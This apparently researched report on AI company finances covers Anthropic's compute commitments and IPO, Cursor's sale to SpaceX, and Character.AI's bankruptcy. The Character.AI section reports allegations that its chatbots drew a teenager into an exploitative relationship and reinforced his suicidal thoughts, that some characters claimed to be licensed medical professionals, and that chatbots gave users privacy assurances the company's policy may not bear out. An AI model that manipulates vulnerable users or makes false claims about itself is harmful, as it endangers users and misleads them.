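Outsiders did not know how much computing Anthropic had ordered until it filed its S-1 in October. In early September, AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) put the total at more than $180 billion, based on Anthropic's own announcements. The S-1 disclosed at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, most of it from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. An amendment on November 2 put all purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion. Rijo found that the amount owed to Google's cloud business had risen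 from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion since the October filing.

Anthropic's computing commitments totaled $900.9 billion by November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of that in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

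At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $68 billion in a year, slightly less than it owes in the first year for computing and related purchases alone. It is counting on growth, and Sacra reports that its annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October.

Anthropic's customers have committed to very little by comparison. At the end of June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, less than two months of sales at October's pace. Roughly 80 percent of first-half revenue came from business customers who pay for what they use, many of whom can cut back at short notice. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Kahn reports that the company has been offering lower prices to businesses that sign non-cancelable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend,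 so it is giving up some revenue to make the rest more certain.

Anthropic signed such one-sided contracts partly because the commitments, though expensive, replace short-term computing that costs even more. The company blamed short-term computing for its third-quarter loss, and it made up about half of all Anthropic's computing costs that quarter. Nolan reports that much of the total relates to Anthropic Direct, the company's own dedicated infrastructure, which it expects to take over from short-term rentals as the sites open.

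At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if the company orders too little computing, its customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. EconoTimes reports that he said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, meaning that it should do better about nine times in ten. That is a sensible rule, but it depends on knowing what a bad outcome looks like. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, so the company has little experience of bad years to base a forecast on.

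Anthropic may not have to pay the full amount. AdValorem reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion relates to contracts that have termination rights or that begin only if certain conditions are met, such as the supplier securing funding or buildings. These terms lower the risk that Anthropic will pay for machines it doesn't need, but raise the risk that it will have too few.

### Suppliers that own shares

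Some of the companies Anthropic will pay are also its shareholders. According to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), the funding round Anthropic announced in May 2026 included $15 billion from large cloud providers, $5 billion of it from Amazon. Anthropic had recently agreed to take up to 5 gigawatts of new computing capacity from Amazon. Nvidia also invested in OpenAI's $122 billion round.

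Critics call this kind of arrangement circular because the supplier's investment comes back to it as sales. Other investors take those sales as evidence of strong demand for AI, which raises the value of the developer and so of the supplier's stake in it. Amazon recorded a gain of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind AI. The gain was ten times what Amazon invested in the May round, and none of it was in cash.

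*Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that the same rise in value that produces a profit at Amazon also produces a charge in Anthropic's accounts. It also proposes a good test of how much circularity matters, which is the share of Anthropic's costs that goes to its own investors.

Supplier money seems too small to explain Anthropic's sales. The cloud providers' $15 billion would pay for about a fifth of the commitments due in the first year, and Anthropic's customers paid it more than $15 billion in six months. Some of Anthropic's suppliers may not be investors. WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX that amount for access to data centers. SpaceX also uses its data centers to build models that compete with Anthropic's.

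The critics have a stronger case about what would happen in a downturn. If Anthropic's sales fell, Amazon could lose income from a large customer and see its shares in that customer drop in value in the same quarter. It might then be less willing to invest more, just when Anthropic needed it to. But a supplier with a large stake has a reason to renegotiate instead of demanding full payment, because a bankruptcy would hurt both its sales and its investment. Amazon couldn't impose its wishes as a shareholder, though. The S-1 describes a class of shares held mainly by "strategic business partners", and those shares generally carry no votes.

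### Falling prices help both sides of the argument

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark, a standard test of ability, had been falling about thirteenfold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, it gives the example of a test of PhD-level science questions. The cost of scoring 75 percent fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months, a much steeper drop than the average.

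For a critic, falling prices are the worst fact about the industry. A customer who pays $1 million this year for a fixed amount of work at a fixed quality would pay about $77,000 for it next year at that rate. Computing contracts that set the price in advance don't get cheaper to match. A much smaller drop would still hurt Anthropic. If it had charged a third less in the third quarter and sold the same amount of work, its revenue would have been $11.3 billion, and it would have had 13 percent of that left after paying for computing, instead of 42 percent.

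Anthropic would reply that its costs fall too. If a model of a given quality needs a thirteenth of the computing it needed a year ago, the same data center can do thirteen times the work, and capacity that looked excessive when Anthropic ordered it may be just enough. This argument is strongest when the saving comes from better models and software, which can run on the machines Anthropic has already booked. If the saving comes from newer chips, competitors who order later will get them, and Anthropic will still owe money on the old ones.

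What customers do with the savings matters most, and the evidence on this favors Anthropic. Its net revenue retention was about 900 percent at the end of September, Rijo reports, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan, but greater use added roughly $6 billion. OpenAI's revenue grew almost 50 percent in a quarter when it was cutting prices aggressively.

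Most customers evidently buy the new model and give it more work, rather than buying last year's quality at a thirteenth of the price and keeping the savings. That is encouraging for both companies, but the newest model protects a developer from falling prices only until a competitor releases a better one. Anthropic's slower third quarter came when users preferred OpenAI's model. Anthropic's research spending keeps its margin at 42 percent, but it also makes the 85 percent possible.

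### The November share sale and how long the money would last

Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, counting cash, short-term investments and a credit line it could draw on. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. The company sold them at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

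*Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97, on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Investors who bought at the open were down by the close, while those who paid the IPO price of $83 were up about 17%.

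The new shareholders can sell whenever they like, but they can't tell the company what to do. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust generally chooses the directors who will make up a majority of the board. If investors lost confidence in Anthropic, its share price would fall and raising more money would become harder, but its managers could go on spending the money the company already had.

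About 97 percent of the shares in the planned sale came from Anthropic rather than earlier investors, so the company should have received nearly all of the proceeds. That gives it roughly $225 billion. The commitments due by the end of 2030 allow a very rough estimate of how long this would last if growth stopped. The estimate spreads the payments after September 2027 evenly and holds all other costs, excluding the donation charges, at their third-quarter level, or about $23 billion a year.

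| | Revenue stays at $80 billion a year | Revenue falls to $40 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in the year to September 2027 | $13 billion | $53 billion |
| Average yearly shortfall after that | $60 billion | $100 billion |
| Money lasts until | End of 2030 | Mid-2029 |

Anthropic could apparently stay solvent for four years even if it stopped growing now, which is its defenders' best argument. OpenAI is in a much worse position, because its cash would run down even if its sales held up. To break even after September 2027, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $140 billion a year, 75 percent more than its October pace. Its revenue grew by 47 percent in the slower of its last two quarters.

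However, the calculation favors Anthropic in two ways. It assumes that the company orders no more computing, though Mowshowitz expects it to need more, and it ends in 2030, when about $450 billion of commitments would remain. Anthropic's reserves give it several years to find out whether its forecasts were right, but they wouldn't cover the contracts if the forecasts were badly wrong.

People who use Claude or ChatGPT would probably notice a shortage of computing capacity long before either company ran out of money. Managers with fixed computing bills and falling sales would look for capacity to free up, and would likely start by limiting free users, as Inflection did when it capped free messages on Pi. OpenAI could save more this way than most companies because free users account for so much of its inference spending.

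## Cursor: a startup that depends on other companies' models

Some business customers that pay Anthropic by usage resell its models inside their own products. One of the largest has been Cursor, a program that helps people write software. A programmer types a request in plain language, Cursor sends it to a model such as Claude with the relevant code, and the model's answer comes back as changes to the code.

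Four classmates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, in 2022, with Michael Truell as chief executive. They built Cursor by adapting VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor, and launched it in March 2023. For most of Anysphere's history, Cursor ran mainly on models bought from other companies. Customers mostly paid Anysphere a monthly subscription, while its model suppliers charged it for each use.

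### Fast growth on thin margins

Few software companies have grown as quickly as Cursor. The blog post *Cursor just hit $2 billion ARR in 26 months* traces the company's annualized revenue up to February 2026, and Sacra's profile, *Cursor*, gives an estimate for May.

| Date | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | $1 million |
| October 2024 | $48 million |
| January 2025 | $100 million |
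| June 2025 | $500 million |
| November 2025 | $1 billion |
| February 2026 | $2 billion |
| May 2026 | $4 billion |

*Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025) reported that Cursor was paying more to serve its customers than it received from them. The company had about 150 employees and was apparently burning less than $10 million a month. At that rate, its reserves of around $1 billion would last more than eight years.

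Growth then increased Cursor's losses. The Information reported a gross margin of minus 23 percent for the quarter ending in January 2026. Annualized revenue was about $1.2 billion in the middle of that quarter, so Cursor probably had about $300 million in sales and a gross loss of about $70 million, not counting salaries.

Cursor's gross margin had turned slightly positive by April, according to Sacra. Sacra's analyst Asplund still gave a figure of about minus 20 percent in June, in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, but that looks like a holdover from the winter. The positive figure also needs care, because The Information names Cursor among the startups that book part of their inference spending as marketing, which raises the gross margin without changing the total loss.

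### One light user and one heavy user

Suppose a coding tool charges $20 a month for unlimited use and pays its supplier 4 cents per request. One customer sends 100 requests a month and another sends 2,000.

| | Light user | Heavy user | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Supplier charges | $4 | $80 | $84 |
| Left for the company | $16 | minus $60 | minus $44 |

The company needs four light users to pay for each heavy one. That mix is hard to keep because a flat price is the best deal for the heaviest users, and a price rise drives away light users first. Agents, which let a model work through a long task by itself, have made the mix even harder to keep. One instruction to an agent can set off dozens of requests, so a light user can become a heavy one without typing more.

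The company could instead let the $20 cover the first $20 of model use and charge for the rest at cost plus 20 percent. The heavy user's bill would rise to $92, and the company would earn $12 on that user instead of losing $60. Its margin on the two customers together would be 25 percent. But the heavy user would pay more than four times as much and would have a good reason to look for another tool.

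Cursor's real customers divided in much the same way. Dotan traced its biggest losses to a group of individual developers whose heavy use ran up large bills with Anthropic, and reported that the company was hurrying to fix its pricing. Businesses paid a fee per person plus a charge for use, and brought far better margins. Selling to them was therefore the obvious way to reduce the losses, and Sacra estimates that large companies account for about 60 percent of revenue. Cursor was still losing money on individual accounts in the spring of 2026.

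### The supplier starts selling to the same customers

A reseller can tolerate high supplier prices if its competitors pay them too. Cursor lost that protection in February 2025, when Anthropic, one of its suppliers, launched its own coding agent, Claude Code.

*The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* (Goel and Rollet, 2026) reports that Anthropic executives had privately reassured Cursor that Claude Code was more of a research effort than a major commercial push. A year later, Claude Code had annualized revenue of $2.5 billion, about half a billion more than Cursor, and developers were announcing online that they had switched.

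Anthropic could also afford a flat price that Cursor couldn't match. The Decoder, citing *Forbes*, reports that a $200-a-month Claude Code subscription could consume up to about $5,000 of computing, compared with a maximum of $2,000 a year earlier. Most subscribers presumably use much less. If the $5,000 is based on what Anthropic charges outside customers, its 85 percent margin on serving them would put its own cost at roughly $750. Cursor would have to pay close to $5,000 to offer the same amount of use.

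Anthropic had its own reasons for wanting to reach programmers directly. Ding, in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, points out that users are the reseller's customers, and that a reseller will move its traffic to the cheapest model on the day a competitor undercuts the current one. Cursor had other suppliers. Dotan called OpenAI's GPT-5, which Cursor offered on the day it came out in August 2025, a possible life raft. But OpenAI was also building a coding agent, Codex, so a better deal from OpenAI would have meant depending on a different competitor.

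One Cursor employee told Goel and Rollet that Cursor had once brought in 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue. That may have been true very early on, but by the end of 2025 Cursor's entire annualized revenue was about an eighth of Anthropic's. By then, Anthropic could easily have survived losing Cursor's business. Cursor's managers also knew that Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, a rival coding startup, while OpenAI was negotiating to buy it.

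### Composer

On January 5, 2026, Truell called a company-wide meeting that one employee described as an "emergency". He told staff that Cursor had to build its own model and would cancel all unnecessary meetings to do it. Staff compared Cursor's prices with those of Claude Code and Codex and began reassuring the largest customers.

Cursor built its model, Composer, from open models that anyone can download, made by the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, and trained them further on coding. Cursor describes version 2.5, released in May, as more than 85 percent its own work.

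A company that runs its own model pays for the computers but not for a supplier's profit. If the hypothetical tool moved its heavy user to a model that cost 1 cent per request, the monthly cost would fall from $80 to $20, and the subscription would just cover it. Sacra credits Composer with Cursor's move into gross profit. But the saving depends on customers accepting the cheaper model, and a programmer with a difficult problem may still insist on the best one.

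With Composer, Cursor also took on the recurring expense of training new models. Cursor said in April 2026 that it wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute".

### The sale to SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX had the opposite problem, with hundreds of thousands of AI chips and too few people using its models. By April, weekly use had fallen 90 percent from its peak, according to the investor Tunguz, and one xAI contractor told Goel and Rollet that Grok was not the best at coding.

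On April 21 Cursor and SpaceX announced that Cursor would train Composer on SpaceX's computers. SpaceX also received the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. If the purchase fell through, SpaceX would owe Cursor a $1.5 billion fee and another $8.5 billion in free computing. Cursor had been negotiating to raise more than $2 billion from investors at a valuation above $50 billion, according to *TechCrunch* reporting cited by devtake. It dropped that round because of the deal, according to a Bloomberg report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

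SpaceX listed on the stock market in June and agreed to buy Cursor days later. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that SpaceX paid entirely in its own shares and that the sale closed on August 14. The price was about 15 times Cursor's annualized revenue. SpaceX's market value had roughly doubled since April, so its shareholders gave up about 2.4 percent of the company instead of 4.8 percent.

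Cursor told customers that the sale would give it the computing power to build stronger models that were also cheaper to run. SpaceX gained a product that programmers already used and a record of their edits, which is valuable for training coding models. Musk said that Grok had improved significantly after training on "a lot" of Cursor data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July, before the sale closed, that xAI had trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor and was offering it on every Cursor plan.

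Morgan Stanley argued that as AI-written code becomes a commodity, profits may go to whoever owns the data and the tool programmers work in (Forrester, 2026, *SpaceX wrapping $60bn Cursor acquisition*). The bank expected Cursor's annualized revenue to reach $33 billion in 2030, more than eight times its level in May 2026. But Anthropic and OpenAI also have a tool and the data from it, so they could take those profits instead.

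### Cursor becomes Grok Build

On November 30 SpaceX retired the Cursor name. The desktop program became Grok Build, the name of an existing SpaceX tool that programmers use by typing commands. That tool now runs on Cursor's agent harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, files and tools. Faisal (2026), in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*, reports that the logo, the editor and customers' existing sessions with their agents survived. SpaceX also rewrote the program and says it is three to ten times faster. Users had to change little at first. For example, they had until December 7 to start typing "@Build" instead of "@Cursor".

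The choice of models matters more. Developers had picked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about whose model it used, according to Ehsan's *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (2026). It now carries the name of one of the competitors. Moon's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI, one of Cursor's first investors, responded to the purchase by announcing that it would withdraw its models on November 12. OpenAI later postponed the withdrawal without setting a new date. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) describes access to OpenAI's models as temporary and lists Anthropic's, Google's and several open models as still available.

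Anthropic had cut off Windsurf over a possible sale to a competitor, but it was still supplying Cursor after Cursor was sold to one. One possible reason is that Anthropic rents data centers from SpaceX and can't easily risk a quarrel with it.

Cursor's users have been luckier than the users of most acquired products. Their code sits in ordinary files that any editor can open, and programmers who want OpenAI's models can use Codex. Businesses that chose Cursor to avoid committing to one AI developer have lost more, because they now buy from one.

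### Weakness or success?

By the usual standards for startups, the sale was a great success. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion about six months before the April deal, and SpaceX paid twice that. The price was nearly 18 times the $3.38 billion Cursor had raised, whereas Microsoft's payment to Inflection was less than half of what Inflection's investors had put in. Cursor wasn't short of money either. Investors were ready to put in money in April, its revenue doubled between February and May, and its gross margin had just turned positive.

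One reason to think Cursor sold from weakness is that its founders gave up their independence. Truell had told staff that he wanted to build a company for the long haul, and the April announcement surprised many of them. Ding reads the sale as a sign that very intelligent founders had considered the path to $100 billion as an independent company and decided not to bet on it. The price partly supports him, since $60 billion was at most 20 percent more than investors were already offering, a modest premium for control of a company growing that fast.

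Cursor probably chose SpaceX over the funding round because it needed computing. The round would have raised a little over $2 billion, while SpaceX was promising $8.5 billion of computing even if it never bought the company. Cursor wouldn't have needed that much if it could have survived by reselling other companies' models. The sale was a success for its owners, who sold because the original business would have been hard to defend.

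Later figures suggest that Cursor sold at a good time. SpaceX's accounts show $608 million of revenue from Cursor between the closing of the sale and the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). That is about $4.6 billion a year, only 15 percent above May's estimate, whereas revenue had doubled in three months in the spring. The two figures may not count revenue in the same way, and the sale may have deterred some customers, especially after OpenAI's announcement. But Cursor was forecasting $6 billion by the end of 2026 when it negotiated with investors in April, and if it had taken their money, it would have had to explain the slowdown to them.

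## Character.AI: millions of users and a bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters or create their own. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to start the company, and they opened the site to the public the next year. Like Cursor, it grew quickly and lost money on its heaviest users. Programmers can justify a bigger bill by the work Cursor does, but Character.AI's users were mostly chatting for fun or companionship, many were young, and few paid anything.

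Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive had to explain the company's finances to a court, and a judge had to consider what should happen to millions of people's private conversations.

### From $150 million to $2.7 billion

*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put $150 million into Character.AI in 2023, at a valuation of $1 billion. Shazeer joked that the company was going to "replace your mom," not Google. Fortune (2023) reported that users had sent nearly 133 million messages to a single video game character. They could also talk to cheese, about a dozen versions of Elon Musk, and 20 versions of Mickey Mouse, a character owned by Disney.

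In August 2024, five months after Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a similar license-and-hire deal with Character.AI, and both founders returned to Google. The Information's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning* reported that employees had worried about how the chatbots were affecting children. After the deal, Character.AI stopped developing its own models.

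Google paid 18 times what investors had put in the year before, but Character.AI was bankrupt 26 months later. Most of the money must have gone to shareholders. If Character.AI had kept a quarter of it, $675 million, it could have paid for four years of computing at the 2024 rate with no revenue.

By the summer of 2025 the company was looking for a buyer or new investors. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* put its annualized revenue at about $30 million, so a $1 billion valuation would have been about 33 times revenue. PYMNTS considered that multiple roughly in line with those of other AI apps.

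### What the chief executive told the court

Colin Adams, the chief executive, filed a declaration explaining how the company ran short of money. Koebler reported its main figures for the technology news site 404 Media, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) also gives them. Adams wrote that Character.AI's technology was expensive to operate and that the company had struggled with profitability "at all times".

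Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, and at times less than $1 million. Total revenue, including advertising, peaked at $5.3 million a month, far less than the company spent on computing.

| Period | Computing per month | Computing per dollar of revenue, at the very least |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $2.60 |
| 2025 | $10.0 million | $1.89 |
| January to August 2026 | $7.0 million | $1.32 |

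The last column divides each month's computing cost by $5.3 million, the company's highest monthly revenue, so the real ratios were worse. In 2024, before the company sold advertising in its app, it probably spent closer to $5 on computing for every dollar of revenue. Some of that computing went to training its own models. The company had stopped training them by 2026, but its monthly computing still cost more than it had ever earned in a month.

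The company also spent $19.7 million on salaries and benefits in the first eight months of 2026, or about $2.5 million a month. In August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement. Many employees had quit because, in the company's words, they "began questioning Character's long-term viability".

### Cents per user

PYMNTS reported that Character.AI had 20 million monthly users as of February 2025. With that many users, the company's revenue in its best month was 26.5 cents per user, and its average monthly computing cost in 2025 was 50 cents per user.

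The user count comes from early 2025, the computing figure covers the whole year, and the peak month probably came after the company began selling advertisements in mid-2025. The user count doesn't affect the comparison much, because both sums are divided by it. If the company had 30 million users, it earned less from each and spent less on each, but it still spent almost two dollars for every dollar it took in.

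Most of Character.AI's revenue in 2025 came from a $9.99 monthly subscription. At that price, $2.8 million a month in revenue means about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4 percent of 20 million users. Covering the 2025 computing bill from subscriptions alone would have taken a million subscribers, or 5 percent of users, and more after app stores took their commission.

Each message cost Character.AI very little, but the number of messages made the service expensive to run. The company and its infrastructure partners said it handled over a billion queries a day, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. At $7 million a month, that is about a fortieth of a cent per query. The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office told the court that users spend an average of two hours a day on the platform, according to Smalley (2026), *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI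 chats*.

The same court filing reported 12 million monthly users. Between 2025 and 2026, the computing bill fell by 30 percent and the number of users by 40 percent, so computing spending per user rose from 50 cents to about 58 cents, even though, according to Sacra, the company halved its cost per token in January 2026. The two user counts come from different sources and may not measure the same thing. If they do, the people who stayed were probably those who talked the most.

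### Cheaper models and more advertising

Adams told the court that the company had moved its inference to cheaper processors and reduced its staff. It also replaced its own models with open-weight ones, the downloadable kind that Cursor used for Composer, and trained them further. To raise revenue, it launched advertising in the app in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026.

These measures had some effect. Computing costs in 2026 were about half their 2024 level, and revenue rose from roughly $2.5 million a month in the summer of 2025 to its peak of $5.3 million. But the company was also changing what people came for, because the model supplies a character's voice, and a new model can make a familiar character sound like somebody else. When Cursor moves a programmer to a cheaper model, the programmer can check whether the code still works, but Character.AI's users have no similar test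 for whether a character is still the same.

404 Media's *'Lobotomized': Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* described the result. (Enshittification is a popular term for companies making a product worse to get more money out of it.) Character.AI had replaced several models that users liked with a set called PipSqueak 2. It had also tightened the limits on free use, added many advertisements and content filters, required proof of age, and begun promoting a feature that animated the characters in video. One popular Reddit post was titled "I'm no longer addicted, I guess", and a discussion of PipSqueak 2 that employees opened on the same forum got about 1,000 comments, almost all negative.

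Satisfied users seldom post in such discussions, so anger is overrepresented on Reddit. The fall in users is better evidence that something had gone wrong, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the company was also turning away teenagers for legal reasons largely unrelated to its costs.

### Lawsuits over minors

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that the company had designed its chatbots to keep children like her son "endlessly engaged".

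In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, including those over the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Kentucky's attorney general also sued, alleging that the company had failed to get verifiable consent from the parents of children under 13 and had used minors' personal disclosures to improve its model. Pennsylvania sued after characters on the site claimed to be licensed medical professionals. In November 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

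In its court papers, the company blamed its failure on high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". According to Adams's figures, computing and salaries together averaged about $9.5 million a month in 2026. Even if revenue had stayed at its peak and the company had paid nothing for lawyers, rent or anything else, it would have lost about $4 million a month. Koebler reports that the company also said its business was unsustainable without the legal problems.

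The lawsuits probably did the most damage by making the company hard to fund or sell. In 2025 it was still discussing a $1 billion valuation. But an investor who might have funded another two years of losses also had to consider claims over injured children, and nobody could predict the total cost of those claims.

### What bankruptcy law protects

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the US, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells its assets. Managers normally stay in charge. The filing pauses most private lawsuits against the company, but government agencies can usually still enforce safety and consumer laws.

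Character.AI chose to sell the business and, in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), asked for a sale "free and clear" of earlier claims, which a court can approve under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. The buyer in such a sale gets the business without its old debts and lawsuits. People who were owed money or had claims over past harm can then seek payment from the sale proceeds. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are generally paid first, ordinary creditors later, and shareholders last.

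In bankruptcy, a user who has paid for a year's subscription has a claim for the unused months, and the first few thousand dollars of that claim rank above ordinary debts. But bankruptcy law gives users no right to continued service, to a particular model or to a character they have talked to every day for two years, and a company can shut down its servers if they cost more than it earns.

Personal data has a little more protection. If a company promised customers not to transfer their personal information, it can sell the information only in a way that fits the promise or with a court's approval. Before approving such a sale, the court must hear from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises on how the sale would affect customers. The court cannot approve a sale that it finds would break other laws.

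The rule has two gaps. It applies only if the company's policy prohibits the transfer, and Character.AI argued that its policy allowed it. The law also defines personal information narrowly, because Congress wrote the definition in 2005 with customer lists in mind. It mainly covers details such as names, addresses and card numbers. Other information counts only if disclosing it would lead to someone identifying or contacting the person, which may or may not be true of a long conversation with an invented character.

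The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the company's policy "ambiguous". It also told the court that Character.AI's chatbots assured people who asked about privacy that nobody would share their conversations without permission. One chatbot described itself as "a safe, confidential space to share openly". A chatbot's improvised assurance may not bind the company as its written policy does, but many users will have read only the assurance.

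### Two bids

Disney made the opening bid, known as a stalking horse bid, which gives other bidders a price to beat. Axios reported that Disney had sent Character.AI a letter in September 2025 demanding that it stop using Disney characters. Disney did not want the app, and offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with some of the company's legal claims.

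In 2024, Google had paid 135 times as much as Disney did. The comparison understates the technology's value, since Disney was licensing only part of it, two years later, from a bankrupt seller. But Google also got the founders, and the price difference fits the British competition authority's argument about Inflection that AI technology keeps little of its value without people who can go on developing it.

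That left the app, the brand, the models and the users. On November 14 the company named an opening bidder for them, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bidder was formed one day before the company picked it. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its owner is Octave Fund I, a venture fund managed by the New York firm Octave Advisors.

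Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December, after raising its bid to $24.7 million in cash and more than $32 million in total. Together with Disney's $20 million, the cash comes to $44.7 million. In 2023, investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion.

Creditors will not get all the cash from the two bids. At August's rate of loss, the company would lose about $22 million, half of that cash, between filing for bankruptcy and December 31, when it expects to complete the sales, though it has probably cut its spending since August. These losses explain why the company was in a hurry, which became the main point of disagreement with the people who wanted to protect its users.

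### The attorneys general and the chats

On October 14 the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that they had an interest in the sale. They set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data. They and the Justice Department also wanted a privacy ombudsman. At a hearing on October 30 the judge, Brendan Shannon, did not require one but encouraged the company to consider it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). He also indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the auction rules. The court later ordered an ombudsman, and the Justice Department appointed Lucy L. Thomson on November 18.

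By then the company had published a template contract for buyers, which contained none of the nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 went further on privacy, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). In it, Character.AI made promises to the buyer about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but those promises expire when the sale closes. They protect the buyer from surprises before it pays, but don't protect users after the sale.

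The sale also depends on a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The order must shield the buyer from liability for conversations from before the sale, and it can't impose duties the buyer hasn't agreed to. A judge who imposed stronger privacy rules would therefore risk losing the buyer.

Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's chat logs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the data covers more than 21 million US accounts, and according to Constantin, the chats of 2.1 million minors were up for auction. The states asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale.

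Character.AI replied that it was not selling data to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said that user information was moving with the platform so people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said that no accounts or data of users under 18 would go to Smirks and Pangs.

The company has a point about adults. If a court kept the chats out of the sale, it would protect users' privacy by destroying what many of them most want to keep, and people can grieve for a companion chatbot much as they do for a person. Asking each user to agree before the transfer would respect both wishes, though it would cause some delay and lose everyone who didn't answer, but the signed contract rules it out.

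Leaving out minors' accounts is a real concession, but it protects only the minors the company can identify. A 15-year-old who gave a false birth date and got past the age checks has an adult's account. The sale also includes the AI models. The company acknowledges that it trains on users' interactions, and Jones points out that deleting a conversation doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. He thinks the court should pause the sale until someone establishes how the company built the models.

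The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has gone further in earlier cases. In 2022 it reached a settlement that required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built with data from children under 13. It had imposed a similar order on the photo app Everalbum over biometric data. The same remedy might do less damage to Character.AI than it appears to, because the company now builds on open-weight models. A buyer could in principle start again from the original model and train it only on adults' conversations. That would still take time and computing, and users who complained bitterly about the last new model might not welcome another.

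In early December the sale still needed the court's approval, and Judge Shannon had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the platform. Character.AI has kept running throughout.

### Does the case show that AI doesn't pay?

Koebler thinks the bankruptcy is one of the first in a series of failures in an AI bubble. According to Bot Mutiny, he argues that many AI companies have the same costs as Character.AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic survive because they keep raising money, while Meta and Google can cover their losses with advertising revenue from other products.

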